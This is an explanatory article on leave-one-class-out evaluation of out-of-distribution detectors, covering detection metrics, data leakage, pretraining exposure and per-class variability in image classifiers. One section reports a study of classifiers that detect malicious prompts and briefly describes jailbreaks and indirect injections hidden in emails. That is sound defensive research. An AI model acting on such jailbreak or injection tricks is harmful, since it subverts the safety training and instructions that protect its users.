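# Leave-one-class-out evaluation of out-of-distribution detection under class imbalance

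## What is out-of-distribution detection, and why test it by holding out a class?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the model's training data. For example, a classifier trained to name eight skin conditions from magnified photographs might be shown a scar, which is not one of the eight. It would still divide its probability among those eight conditions and give the most likely one as its diagnosis. A safer system would at least signal that the image fits none of them.

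In 2019 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration tested 64 competing teams on this problem. ISIC (2019) supplied 25,331 training images of eight diseases and announced that the test would include an outlier class absent from them. Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, found that the 25 best algorithms recognised 11% of the outlier images as outliers, about the rate expected from guessing at random among nine labels. The algorithms gave 47% of these images a malignant diagnosis, most often basal cell carcinoma, probably because both that cancer and most of the outliers are pink. The outliers were mainly scars and benign inflammation such as eczema and psoriasis, so a clinic relying on these diagnoses would have ordered many needless biopsies. Dermatologists also found the category hard, but on the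 images they rated they were right 26% of the time, compared with 6% for the algorithms.

*Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* counts 2,047 outliers among the 8,238 test images, about a quarter of the set. Researchers still use this test set, but not always with the outliers. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* excludes them because its model covers only the eight diseases. That is reasonable for measuring diagnosis, but it removes the hardest part of the test, which is recognizing images that show none of those diseases.

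### The task and the usual scores

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes semantic shift, where the input belongs to a new class, from covariate shift, where the class is familiar but the style, camera or setting is not. OOD detection mostly concerns semantic shift. A class present in training is a known class, and its examples are in-distribution. In a leave-one-class-out test, the experimenter removes one class (the held-out class) from training and brings it back at test time as the unseen class. Each run with a different held-out class is a fold.

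A detector gives each input a detection score, which is higher when the input looks less familiar, and flags inputs that score above a threshold. The simplest score uses the classifier's own output. The classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The largest of these is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and its negative is the detection score. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, but warned against taking the probability literally, because a handwritten-digit classifier given random noise assigned its top class an average probability of 91%.

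The energy score is −log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ), where zᵢ is the logit of class i. It is low when at least one logit is large and high when none is.

Distance scores instead use the features, which are the activations in the network's last hidden layer. One version measures how far an input's features lie from those of its k-th nearest training example. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues, 2026) tests this version, among others, on brain signals.

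### Measuring detection

Suppose a classifier trained without dermatofibroma, a benign skin growth, scores eight images, two of which show dermatofibromas. The dermatofibromas get the highest and fourth-highest detection scores. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random held-out example gets a higher score than a random known one. The two dermatofibromas and six known images form 2 × 6 = 12 pairs. The first dermatofibroma outranks all six known images and the second outranks four, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

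AUROC needs no threshold and depends only on the order of the scores, so MSP can work even though its probabilities are inflated. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, and tested it on pictures of scenes from another collection. Although the network gave the scenes an average top probability of 72%, the AUROC was 95% because the CIFAR-10 images usually scored higher.

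Average precision is computed from the same ranking. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are held-out ones, and recall is the share of held-out images that the detector has flagged. Moving the threshold down the list gives a series of precision and recall values, and

AP = Σₖ Pₖ × (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁),

so each precision counts in proportion to the recall gained at that step. In the example, precision is 1/1 at the first dermatofibroma and 2/4 at the second, and each adds half of the recall. The average precision is therefore 0.75. A random detector scores roughly the share of positives in the test set, here 0.25. This share is the prevalence, and an average precision means little without it.

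FPR95 is measured at a single threshold, set so that 95% of known examples pass as known. It is the share of held-out examples that also pass, so lower is better.

From here on, held-out examples count as the positives, meaning the examples to detect. Papers differ on this convention. AUROC stays the same if the positives and negatives are swapped and the scores reversed, but the area under the precision-recall curve changes. In the CIFAR-10 test with scenes, Hendrycks and Gimpel reported 89% with the known images as positives and 97% with the scenes as positives, where random scoring would give 33% and 67%. FPR95 can also refer to two different quantities, depending on the convention. As defined above, it gets its name from treating known examples as the positives, as *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang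 and colleagues, 2024) treats the unseen images as positives, so a false positive is a known image that the detector flags.

Expected calibration error (ECE) has nothing to do with ranking. It asks whether the classifier's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One sorts N predictions into M bins by confidence (*SkinCLIP-VL* (2026) uses 15) and computes

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

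where Bₘ is the set of predictions in bin m, acc their accuracy and conf their average confidence. If 200 of 1,000 predictions fall in a bin with average confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.80, that bin adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

Skin image datasets also have class imbalance, meaning that the known classes differ greatly in size. HAM10000, a widely used collection, contains 6,705 images of moles and 115 of dermatofibromas according to *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis*, an imbalance ratio of 58 between the largest class and the smallest. Classes with many training examples are called head classes, and those with few are called tail classes. Two common training adjustments alter the outputs used to compute detection scores. Label smoothing changes the training targets by taking a small share of probability from the true class and spreading it equally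 over all classes. Class weighting multiplies each example's training loss, the penalty for a wrong answer, by a factor set by its class, usually larger for rarer classes.

### The case against foreign datasets

Testing out-of-distribution detection requires examples from outside the training distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel took most of their images from other datasets, and this became common practice. For example, researchers train a model on CIFAR-10, then check whether the detector flags house numbers, scenes or noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel's text experiments were closer to holding out classes. They removed 5 of 20 newsgroup subjects from training and got an AUROC of 75% on the missing ones, while removing 12 of 52 news subjects from another collection gave 95%.

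In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2019) objected to testing detectors on foreign datasets. They argued that a deployed classifier should tolerate some changes and flag others. An object recogniser should tolerate a new camera or a different image compression, but flag a new kind of object. Foreign datasets introduce both kinds of change. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in what they depict, but also in colour, texture and layout, and a detector can succeed on those three differences alone. Even a foreign dataset of ordinary objects is affected by how its images were collected and cropped. It may also share classes with the original dataset. Tiny ImageNet, a popular choice, contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all CIFAR-10 classes.

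Ahmed and Courville supported this with a deliberately crude detector. It modelled the colour values of individual pixels in CIFAR-10 with a mixture of three bell curves per channel, so it had no information about shapes or objects. On four of five standard test sets from other datasets, it reached an average precision between 96.8% and 99.8%. It got 58% on the fifth, a set of scene crops, many of them nearly uniform in colour, but measuring how much edge each image contains gave about 87.5% on that set. When they instead held out each CIFAR-10 class in turn, the pixel model averaged 11.17%, barely above the 10% of a random detector, while MSP from a real classifier averaged about 35%.

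The drop from 97 to 11 somewhat overstates the contrast, because random guessing gets a higher average precision when unseen images make up more of the test, as they probably did in the foreign sets. Still, detection using pixel colours is nearly perfect on four of the foreign tests and almost useless on the held-out classes.

Holding out a class from a dataset keeps the source, camera and curation roughly constant, so the held-out examples differ from the rest mainly in what they depict. The test also resembles practical uses of out-of-distribution detection. Ahmed and Courville mention a species-identification app that should send a possible new species to an expert, and a diagnostic tool faced with a novel pathology. In both cases, examples of the new class come from the same source as examples of the known classes.

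Recent work supports the worry about collection quirks, at least for detectors that use some OOD images for fitting. Such a detector is usually tested on fresh images from the same OOD dataset. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) compared this test with a stricter one that leaves the whole test dataset out of the fitting. With CIFAR-100 (a hundred-class sibling of CIFAR-10) as the known data, the AUROC of a linear detector on the network's features fell from 94.5% on the usual test to 74.7% on the stricter one. A score with no fitting reached 80.8%, so the fitted detector had learned to recognise a particular dataset and had become worse at detecting novelty. Not every score has this problem. MSP has nothing to fit, and choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset caused no inflation in Lee and Kang's tests.

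Foreign datasets can also make poor tests because they are too similar to the training data. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) examined four supposedly distant datasets that researchers have long paired with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. It measured how closely each image resembled its nearest ImageNet neighbour, using the embeddings of CLIP, a model trained on images and text. At the threshold that kept 95% of real ImageNet images, between 93.7% and 99.3% of the foreign images also passed, and one was a near-exact copy of an ImageNet photograph. This is a crude measure of resemblance, and it does not prove that the datasets can't be told apart from ImageNet. But Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, cites earlier work in which more than half the images in some popular OOD sets showed objects from the known classes.

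### Two other ways to split one dataset

Ahmed and Courville also rejected a related design, in which one class is known and all the others are anomalies. With handwritten digits, that means training on the 3s and asking the model to flag the other nine digits, then repeating for each digit. This uses the same data as a leave-one-class-out test, but the model no longer has to tell several known classes apart, so the test is a poor match for a classifier that must. It also doesn't much resemble the situations that call for a one-class model. A factory inspecting one product, for example, wants to find subtle defects in that product, not objects of a completely different kind.

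Treating several known classes as one "normal" class can also make anomalies harder to detect. *What Is Wrong with One-Class Anomaly Detection?* (Park, Moon and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem in normal data that contain several unlabelled classes. One-class methods tend to draw a single loose boundary around all the data, so they miss anomalies that fall between the classes. The paper instead clusters the normal data and trains an ordinary classifier with the clusters as classes. On a group of digits with mixed shapes, this raised AUROC from 69.7%, the best one-class result, to 92.6%. The method came first in 12 of the 16 groupings tested but lost on several kinds of traffic sign. These results suggest that distinctions among known classes help a detector, and a leave-one-class-out test lets the model keep them.

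A second alternative is to split the classes only once. Open-set recognition, which has nearly the same goal as OOD detection, often works this way. Yang and colleagues give the example of training on the first six digits and testing on the other four. Ahmed and Courville object that the result can depend on luck. Even within one dataset, some quirks belong to particular classes. Photographers usually show ringneck snakes, which are small, in someone's hand, and race cars on race tracks. A detector that responds to hands or tarmac will look good if those classes happen to be held out. Holding out each class in turn does not remove these advantages, but the result no longer depends on one lucky split.

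### What researchers use now

General image work still tests detectors on images from other datasets by default. OpenOOD v1.5, by Zhang and colleagues, is the usual reference, and it divides the unseen data into near-OOD (hard) and far-OOD (easy).

| Known data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
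| ImageNet (1,000 or 200 classes) | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

The benchmark addresses some of the older criticism. Its makers removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 scene images that overlapped with CIFAR. The hard set SSB-hard draws its 980 categories from the larger collection to which ImageNet belongs, so it resembles a held-out-class test. For ImageNet, though, the near and far labels are based on how well existing detectors perform, so "near" means little more than that those detectors find the set difficult. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the same pairings, and *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) adds an "extreme" group of digits and clothing pictures and a set of synthetic images that imitate faults such as sensor failure.

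Images from other domains are still worth including in the tests, because holding out a class only tests images from the training domain. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on images from a single visual domain, such as medical scans. They proved that a network that compresses its input optimally for classification discards the features that mark the domain, because these are identical across the classes and don't help tell them apart. In practice, they measured an FPR95 of 53% on handwritten digits, which should be trivial to reject. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes the same collapse across eight single-domain datasets, from tissue slides to yoga poses. A skin classifier could therefore do well on a held-out disease and still accept a photograph of a shoe.

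Researchers often split a dataset by class when the data are specialised and no other dataset resembles what a user would plausibly encounter. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* treats four of the eight ISIC 2019 diseases as known and the other four as unseen, and rotates the unseen classes only in its tissue-slide tests. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends leaving out one or more classes as a simple way to get OOD data from a single dataset. Mulder and colleagues used brain recordings of people imagining movements and held out each movement in turn, training on the others and testing on all of them. Their detectors reached an AUROC of at most about 0.7, and for many of the people recorded, the models' uncertainty was higher for the movements in the training data than for the held-out one.

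## How is a leave-one-class-out evaluation run, and what invalidates it?

Suppose there are K classes and S random seeds, which fix a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. A leave-one-class-out evaluation then has eight steps:

1. Divide the data into training, validation and test parts. Keep everything from one patient, or from one source of another kind, in the same part.
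2. Pick a class to hold out. Delete its examples from the training and validation parts and keep them in the test part.
3. Build a classifier with K − 1 outputs. Recompute whatever depends on the training data, such as the constants that normalise the images and any class weights.
4. Train the classifier from random starting weights. Use only known classes to choose settings and to decide when to stop.
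5. Compute a detection score for every test example, known or held-out.
6. Compute AUROC, average precision and FPR95. Record the prevalence and the accuracy on the known classes as well.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for each seed.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 for each class. Report every fold separately, with its spread over seeds, before taking any average over folds.

Leave-one-class-out evaluation with K classes and S seeds takes K × S training runs, so the eight diseases of ISIC 2019 with five seeds would need 40. Each classifier is trained without one of the diseases, so a clinic would not use any of them. The evaluation tests the training method, and the final classifier still has to be trained on all eight diseases.

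Step 2 discards the held-out class's training images, which leaves few images to test on when the class is rare. A test part with a fifth of the data would contain only about 23 of HAM10000's 115 dermatofibroma images. All 115 can be used for testing, since the classifier was trained on none of them, but only if the patients they came from contributed no other images to the training part.

### Holding out several classes at once

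A classifier in use may receive examples from several new classes. *Toward an Efficient Multi-class Classification in an Open Universe* (Dhifli and Diallo, 2016) proposed Leave-P-Class-Out cross-validation for this case. The experimenter lists every combination of P classes, picks one at random, sets aside all examples of those classes, and divides the remaining examples into N equal parts. The experimenter then trains the classifier on all but one part and tests it on that part plus all the set-aside examples, repeating this until each part has been used for testing. The same procedure is then repeated with another combination.

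A full evaluation takes C(K, P) × N training runs, where C(K, P) = K! / (P! (K − P)!) is the number of combinations. With N = 5, the count grows quickly:

| Classes (K) | Held out together (P) | Combinations | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 40 |
| 8 | 2 | 28 | 140 |
| 8 | 4 | 70 | 350 |
| 10 | 5 | 252 | 1,260 |
| 40 | 4 | 91,390 | 456,950 |

Dhifli and Diallo stopped after 10 combinations, or 50 runs. This reduces the computation, but some classes may never be held out. If an experimenter draws 4 of 40 classes at random 10 times, each class has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of being missed. Dividing the classes into fixed groups and holding out each group in turn avoids this, although it tests fewer combinations.

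Holding out more classes also changes the make-up of the test. One of Dhifli and Diallo's experiments used 400 photographs of 40 people, ten of each. With 32 people held out, each test contained all 320 of their photographs but only 16 of the eight known people. The new method scored almost 95% on the F-measure, which combines precision and recall and was averaged here over classes in proportion to their size. But a program that labelled every photograph as unknown would have scored about 93%, if the 32 unseen people count as one class. Scores for different numbers of held-out classes are therefore hard to compare unless the experimenter fixes the proportion of test examples that come from those classes.

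### Tuning on the held-out class

A fold is valid only if the held-out class had no influence on the model or the detector before the test. The easiest way to break this rule is to use the held-out class to tune the detector's settings, such as a threshold or the number of neighbours in a distance score. If an experimenter tries several values and keeps the one that best separates that class from the others, the result will overstate how well the detector recognises a class that is really new.

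Dhifli and Diallo's own experiments probably contain this leak. Their detector draws a sphere around the training examples of each known class and rejects anything outside all the spheres. In one version, for each number of held-out classes, they chose the change in radius that gave the highest F-measure, and they described no separate validation data for this choice. The leak seems to have done little harm, because shrinking every sphere by a fixed 30% worked nearly as well in most tests. Other detectors may be more sensitive to their settings.

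Choosing a threshold can leak information about the held-out classes in the same way. In *OOD-SEG*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a system that labels the pixels of surgical images by organ or tissue. They chose the threshold that worked best on average across all their folds, counting both the known pixels the system accepted and labelled correctly and the held-out pixels it flagged. This is a sensible way to prepare a system for later use, but the same folds can't then show how well the threshold works, because they used every held-out class to choose it. Their AUROC and precision-recall results don't have this problem, and FPR95 wouldn't either, because none of these measures uses a threshold tuned on held-out examples.

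The clean way to tune a detector is on unseen classes other than those used in the test. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther, 2022) divides ImageNet classes into known, negative and unknown classes. The classifier learns to name the known classes. The negative classes are examples of what to reject, and are used in both training and validation. The unknown classes appear only in the test.

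A leave-one-class-out evaluation can use this idea by holding out a second class. To choose settings for the melanoma fold, for example, one trains classifiers without melanoma and one other disease, then checks how well the detector finds the other disease. Melanoma is not used until the final test. Eight diseases form 28 pairs, and each pair needs only one classifier, because the one trained without melanoma and dermatofibroma can help to tune both folds. Adding the eight final classifiers gives 36 training runs per seed instead of 8. If the setting affects training itself, each candidate value needs its own 28 classifiers. A score with nothing to tune, such as MSP, needs only the 8 final runs.

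Early stopping, which means ending training when some validation measure is at its best, is less obviously a form of tuning, but it can greatly affect the results. Palechor and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on 116 dog breeds and tested it with 166 kinds of non-animal, such as bagels and cabs, as the unknown classes. They set the threshold so that 1% of the non-animals passed as dogs. The classifier accepted and correctly named 32.6% of the dogs after 120 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 54.3% after 20. Without a threshold, its accuracy on dogs was almost the same at both points, at 67.8% and 66.7% respectively.

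Palechor and colleagues picked epoch 20 legitimately, using other four-legged animals as the negative classes. The improvement would have looked just as real if they had picked it by looking at the bagels and cabs. Stopping early does not always help. When they chose the epoch the same way for a classifier of 30 hunting dog breeds, the share at the same 1% level fell from 18.9% to 13.4%. An experimenter who checks the held-out class after every epoch can therefore choose from a wide range of results, even if the detector has no settings.

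### Shared patients and sources

If two photographs of the same mole are split between the training and test sets, the test photograph will resemble a training image for reasons unrelated to its class. Its detection score will probably be low, and if this happens to many known examples, AUROC rises even though the detector is no better at identifying new diseases.

Wang and colleagues prevented this by splitting their data by both patient and class. They made four groups of patients (or pigs, in one dataset) and four groups of classes, giving 4 × 4 = 16 folds. In each fold, they trained the network on three groups of patients and three groups of classes, then tested it on the remaining patients, using images of both the known and held-out classes. They did not use the training patients' images of the held-out classes. Every class is held out in four folds, each with different test patients.

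Recordings over time need extra care when the data are split. In *Personalized Activity Recognition with Deep Triplet Embeddings*, Burns, Boyer and colleagues (2022) classified physical activities from motion sensors in watches and other wearable devices. They cut each recording into windows of four or ten seconds, with neighbouring windows overlapping by 80%. A random split of the windows would have put nearly identical stretches of movement in both the training and test sets, so they kept each person's data in a single fold. Some of their methods also compare a test recording with earlier recordings of the same person. For those methods, they cut each recording in half before making the windows.

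Burns and colleagues held out a random 30% of the activities in each of five folds. They held out the same activities for every method, which makes the comparison between methods fair. But any given activity has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of never being held out. The fixed groups used by Wang and colleagues prevent this.

### Outliers that contain the class

Some detectors use outlier exposure, which trains the model to make low-confidence predictions on an extra set of examples from outside the known classes. If that set contains the held-out class, the fold tests whether the detector recognizes a class it saw in training instead of whether it can detect a new one.

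Palechor and colleagues' results show how different these two tasks are. They compared an ordinary classifier with two that also trained on the negative classes. One had an additional output for "none of the known classes", and the other learned to spread its probability equally over the known classes for negative images. Both beat the ordinary classifier on new images of the negative classes, but most of that advantage disappeared on the unknown classes. At a threshold that let 10% of unknown images pass, the ordinary classifier accepted and correctly named 44.3% of the hunting dogs, compared with 47.6% for the equal-probability method and only 33.9% for the one with an additional output.

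Researchers therefore remove the benchmark's classes from the outlier set. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) took their outliers for CIFAR-10 from a collection of 80 million small images after removing the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. For ImageNet tests, they used the full ImageNet collection of about 22,000 classes without the 1,000 classes in the standard benchmark. Filtering by label can miss some images, because an object from a removed class can appear in the background of a picture labelled as something else.

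Even a few leaked images in the outlier set might affect the results. Liznerski and colleagues tested one normal class at a time, training a classifier with a single outlier image and searching for the images that gave the best and worst test results. Averaged over ten ImageNet classes, the AUROC was 75.5% with the best image and 26.3% with the worst. These are extremes, because the search used the test scores. They also found that leave-one-class-out tests need more outliers to reach strong performance, so a single leaked image would probably have less effect there. The outlier set still deserves the same check as the training data.

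### Has a pretrained model already seen the class?

Leakage from pretraining is the hardest to prevent. Many classifiers now start from an encoder, a network already trained on a huge collection of images or text to turn them into useful features. The experimenter can delete dermatofibroma from the skin images, but not from the encoder's pretraining data, and often can't even find out whether it was there.

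Liznerski and colleagues ran leave-one-class-out tests with and without CLIP, which had learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions. They used CIFAR-10 and a set of 30 ImageNet classes. Their simplest CLIP detector needed no further training. It compares an image with the phrase "a photo of a …" for each known class and with one extra phrase, "a photo of something". The detection score is the share of probability that goes to the extra phrase:

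s(x) = exp(100 · sim(x, "something")) / Σⱼ exp(100 · sim(x, phrase j)),

where sim is the cosine similarity between the features of the image and those of the phrase, and the sum runs over all the phrases, including the extra one. The table gives the average AUROC in per cent.

| Data | Classifier with outliers, no CLIP | CLIP without further training | CLIP trained with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
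| 30 ImageNet classes | 88.2 | 97.8 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 92.2 | 98.4 |

CLIP was better on both datasets, even without training on them. But it's hard to call the removed class unseen. The 30 ImageNet classes include ambulances, strawberries and soccer balls, and the 400 million captioned web images CLIP was trained on must include plenty of each. The untrained CLIP detector also uses the same model in every fold, and only the name missing from the list of phrases changes.

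Pretraining may not explain all of CLIP's advantage, because the CLIP detectors were also given the names of the known classes. The classifier without CLIP learned only to separate the outliers from a single "normal" group containing all the known classes. It never learned to tell those classes apart, and class distinctions can help detection.

Liznerski and colleagues questioned whether using pretrained models in such experiments is sound, since the pretraining data may overlap with the anomalies. In their defence, they cited a check by CLIP's developers, who removed overlapping data and found only an insignificant average drop in performance. The check covered near-copies of test images, so it is reassuring about memorisation of those images. It provides little evidence about the effect of exposure to the class, because removing a copy of one strawberry photograph leaves all the other strawberries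 in the pretraining data.

CLIP did much worse on images unlike ordinary web photographs. In tests with one handwritten digit as the normal class, the CLIP detector, used without further training, averaged an AUROC of 59.0%, while a small network trained only on the normal digit exceeded 95%. On photographs of manufactured products with subtle defects, CLIP averaged 56.4%, compared with 64.0% for a network trained only on normal products. These results are consistent with the idea that CLIP's success depends on its training data, though the prompts may also describe subtle defects poorly.

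More recent encoders raise the same question. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, examined 59 pairings of a pretrained encoder with a detection task, 51 for images and 8 for text. They left the encoders unchanged and fitted two detectors to the features of unlabelled known examples. One was the Mahalanobis distance,

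s(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where z is the input's feature vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the known features. It measures how far an input lies from the average, allowing for how much the features normally vary. The other detector used a small generative model to judge whether an input looks typical of its immediate surroundings in feature space.

Both detectors generally improved as the encoders grew. With 200 ImageNet classes as the known data and the hard OpenOOD sets as the unseen data, the Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.71 with the smallest version of the image encoder DINOv3 and 0.89 with the largest tested. The gap between the two detectors shrank from 0.093 to 0.005. On a set of user requests with unseen purposes, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.90 as the language model Qwen3 grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

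Barkley and colleagues attribute the larger encoders' better results to features that separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs more clearly. They did not test whether the pretraining data included the held-out classes. The three DINOv3 models belong to one family and presumably share the same pretraining images, so greater exposure to those classes can't easily explain why the larger models did better. But a larger encoder might also retain more about the classes in its pretraining data. Separating the two explanations would require pretraining encoders of several sizes with and without a given class.

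For a network trained from scratch, a fold measures whether the detector notices a class the network has never encountered. For a pretrained network, it measures whether the detector can tell the task's classes from a class outside the task. This is useful for a shop's product classifier, for example, because most of the unlisted objects it receives will be ones its encoder already represents well. The score is weaker evidence of how well the detector would notice a new disease or a newly invented device, because the encoder can't have been trained on either.

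Training from scratch prevents exposure to the held-out class through pretraining, but a network trained only on a small dataset may have much weaker features than the system people will use. Comparing results with and without pretraining shows how much pretraining affects detection, but not whether the difference comes from exposure to the class or from better features in general. A stronger test holds out a class that the encoder cannot have seen in pretraining, such as one that exists only in private records or appeared after the pretraining data were collected.

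### Class, dataset or category?

Sometimes it is better to hold out a dataset than a class. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) studied classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to detect malicious prompts, meaning attempts to make the model do something harmful or disobey its instructions. Fomin combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and merged two that were nearly the same, which left 17 to hold out.

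A classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where prompts from every dataset appear in both the training and test data. When Fomin held out each whole dataset in turn, the AUC over all the held-out prompts was 0.912. With three other language models, the gap between the two AUCs was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

The likely reason is that the classifier can infer a prompt's label from its source. Six of the 17 datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so recognising the dataset was enough to classify their prompts. Another classifier could identify the source from the same activations 89% of the time. Accuracy also fell on mixed datasets. On one that was half malicious, it was 94.5% when the training data included other prompts from that dataset and 69.1% when they did not. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting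 the datasets and removing the features that best identify them, but the best improved accuracy by only 0.7 points.

Fomin also held out whole categories of prompt. Harmful requests ask for dangerous help directly. Jailbreaks use tricks such as role-play to get around a model's safety training, and indirect injections hide commands in emails or other material the model reads.

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset held out | Accuracy, whole category held out |
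|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Holding out whole categories lowered the overall AUC by a further 2.8 points. Most of the drop came from harmful requests, a category with two very similar datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench. When only one of them is held out, the classifier can still learn from the other. A category average also hides large differences between datasets. With single datasets held out, the classifier caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench. Both tests are worth running, because holding out a dataset removes only its own examples from training, while holding out a category removes similar datasets too.

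These figures measure how well a classifier recognises unseen attacks, not how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. The classifier has two known classes, malicious and benign, and every held-out prompt belongs to one of them. If the held-out dataset contains harmless emails, the correct answer is "benign" even if the emails look strange, whereas an OOD detector that treated the dataset as unseen would have to flag them. The 0.912 therefore can't be compared with an AUROC from a leave-one-class-out test, where the positives are the unseen examples.

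Similar classes also have opposite effects in the two tests. Training on AdvBench helps a classifier recognise HarmBench as malicious, but in OOD detection, training on similar classes makes a held-out class look familiar and so harder to flag. Holding out one dog breed and keeping 115 others is therefore a much harder test than holding out all dogs and keeping only vehicles. The held-out classes should resemble the new classes expected in use. A clinic that expects a rare variant of a disease it already knows should hold out one variant, while a clinic that expects a different kind of disease should hold out the whole group.

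Image sources can still affect the result when the held-out unit is a class. If one hospital supplied most of the images of a disease, holding out the disease also removes most of that hospital's images from training, and the detector may then respond to the hospital's camera. Fomin suggests checking for this by training a classifier to identify the source. If the classifier can do so, one can compare the held-out disease only with known diseases photographed at the same hospital.

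## How much does the result depend on which class is held out?

The choice of held-out class can change the score severalfold, even when all the classes are the same size, as they are in CIFAR-10, which has 6,000 images of each. Ahmed and Courville trained an image classifier on nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes and scored test images from all ten with MSP, using three random seeds for each held-out class. A random detector would get an average precision of about 10%, since a tenth of the test images came from the held-out class.

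| Held-out class | Average precision (%) | Spread over seeds | Accuracy on known classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 49.1 | ±0.5 | 95.9 |
| Bird | 46.6 | ±1.3 | 95.9 |
| Airplane | 43.3 | ±1.1 | 96.0 |
| Frog | 40.9 | ±0.8 | 95.7 |
| Cat | 38.1 | ±1.3 | 97.1 |
| Horse | 36.2 | ±0.8 | 95.6 |
| Ship | 28.4 | ±0.8 | 95.7 |
| Truck | 27.2 | ±0.7 | 96.0 |
| Dog | 25.4 | ±1.2 | 96.6 |
| Automobile | 14.1 | ±1.3 | 95.8 |
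| Mean | 34.9 | ±0.4 | 96.0 |

The standard deviation across held-out classes is about 11 points, while changing the seed typically moves a result by about 1 point. Automobiles were probably hardest because trucks remained among the known classes, so the classifier could confidently classify a car as a truck. But resemblance between two classes doesn't determine the score by itself, because trucks scored almost twice as high when they were held out and automobiles stayed in training.

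Holding out a class also changes the classification task. Accuracy was highest when cats were held out and second highest when dogs were, presumably because the classifier no longer had to tell cats and dogs apart.

The benefit of a new method can also depend on the held-out class. Ahmed and Courville gave the network a second task, predicting an image's rotation, hoping it would learn more about the shapes of objects. This raised the mean average precision from 34.9% to 40.2%, but the gain was 15 points when cats were held out and 1 point when ships were.

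### Similar classes and smaller datasets

Ahmed and Courville repeated the test on STL-10, another balanced dataset with ten classes of animals and vehicles, but only 500 labelled training images per class. The mean average precision fell to 21.1%, while a random detector would again score 10%. The results ranged from 14.5% with cars held out to 29.1% with birds held out.

They also built five harder tests from groups of similar ImageNet classes. Each class has about 1,300 training images and 50 test images. The groups differ in size, so a random detector's score also differs between them.

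| Group | Classes | Random detector (%) | Mean average precision (%) | Hardest class | Easiest class | Accuracy on known classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hounds | 12 | 8.3 | 23.9 | Bloodhound, 16.4 | Bluetick, 34.4 | 85.1 |
| Cars | 10 | 10.0 | 21.5 | Ambulance, 11.1 | Model T, 26.8 | 77.2 |
| Snakes | 9 | 11.1 | 18.6 | Green snake, 12.4 | Water snake, 24.5 | 69.7 |
| Spiders | 6 | 16.7 | 21.2 | *Argiope aurantia*, 13.0 | Black widow, 29.2 | 68.4 |
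| Fungi | 6 | 16.7 | 42.6 | Coral fungus, 25.4 | Stinkhorn, 52.4 | 88.2 |

The spider and fungus tests have the same number of classes and images, yet the detector did far better on fungi. One likely reason is that the classifier identified only 68% of the known spiders correctly, and a known spider it is unsure about gets a high detection score, as an unseen one should. The detector did worse than random on *Argiope aurantia*, a black and yellow garden spider, because the classifier tended to be more confident about this species than about the spiders it had trained on.

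### Does a more accurate classifier detect better?

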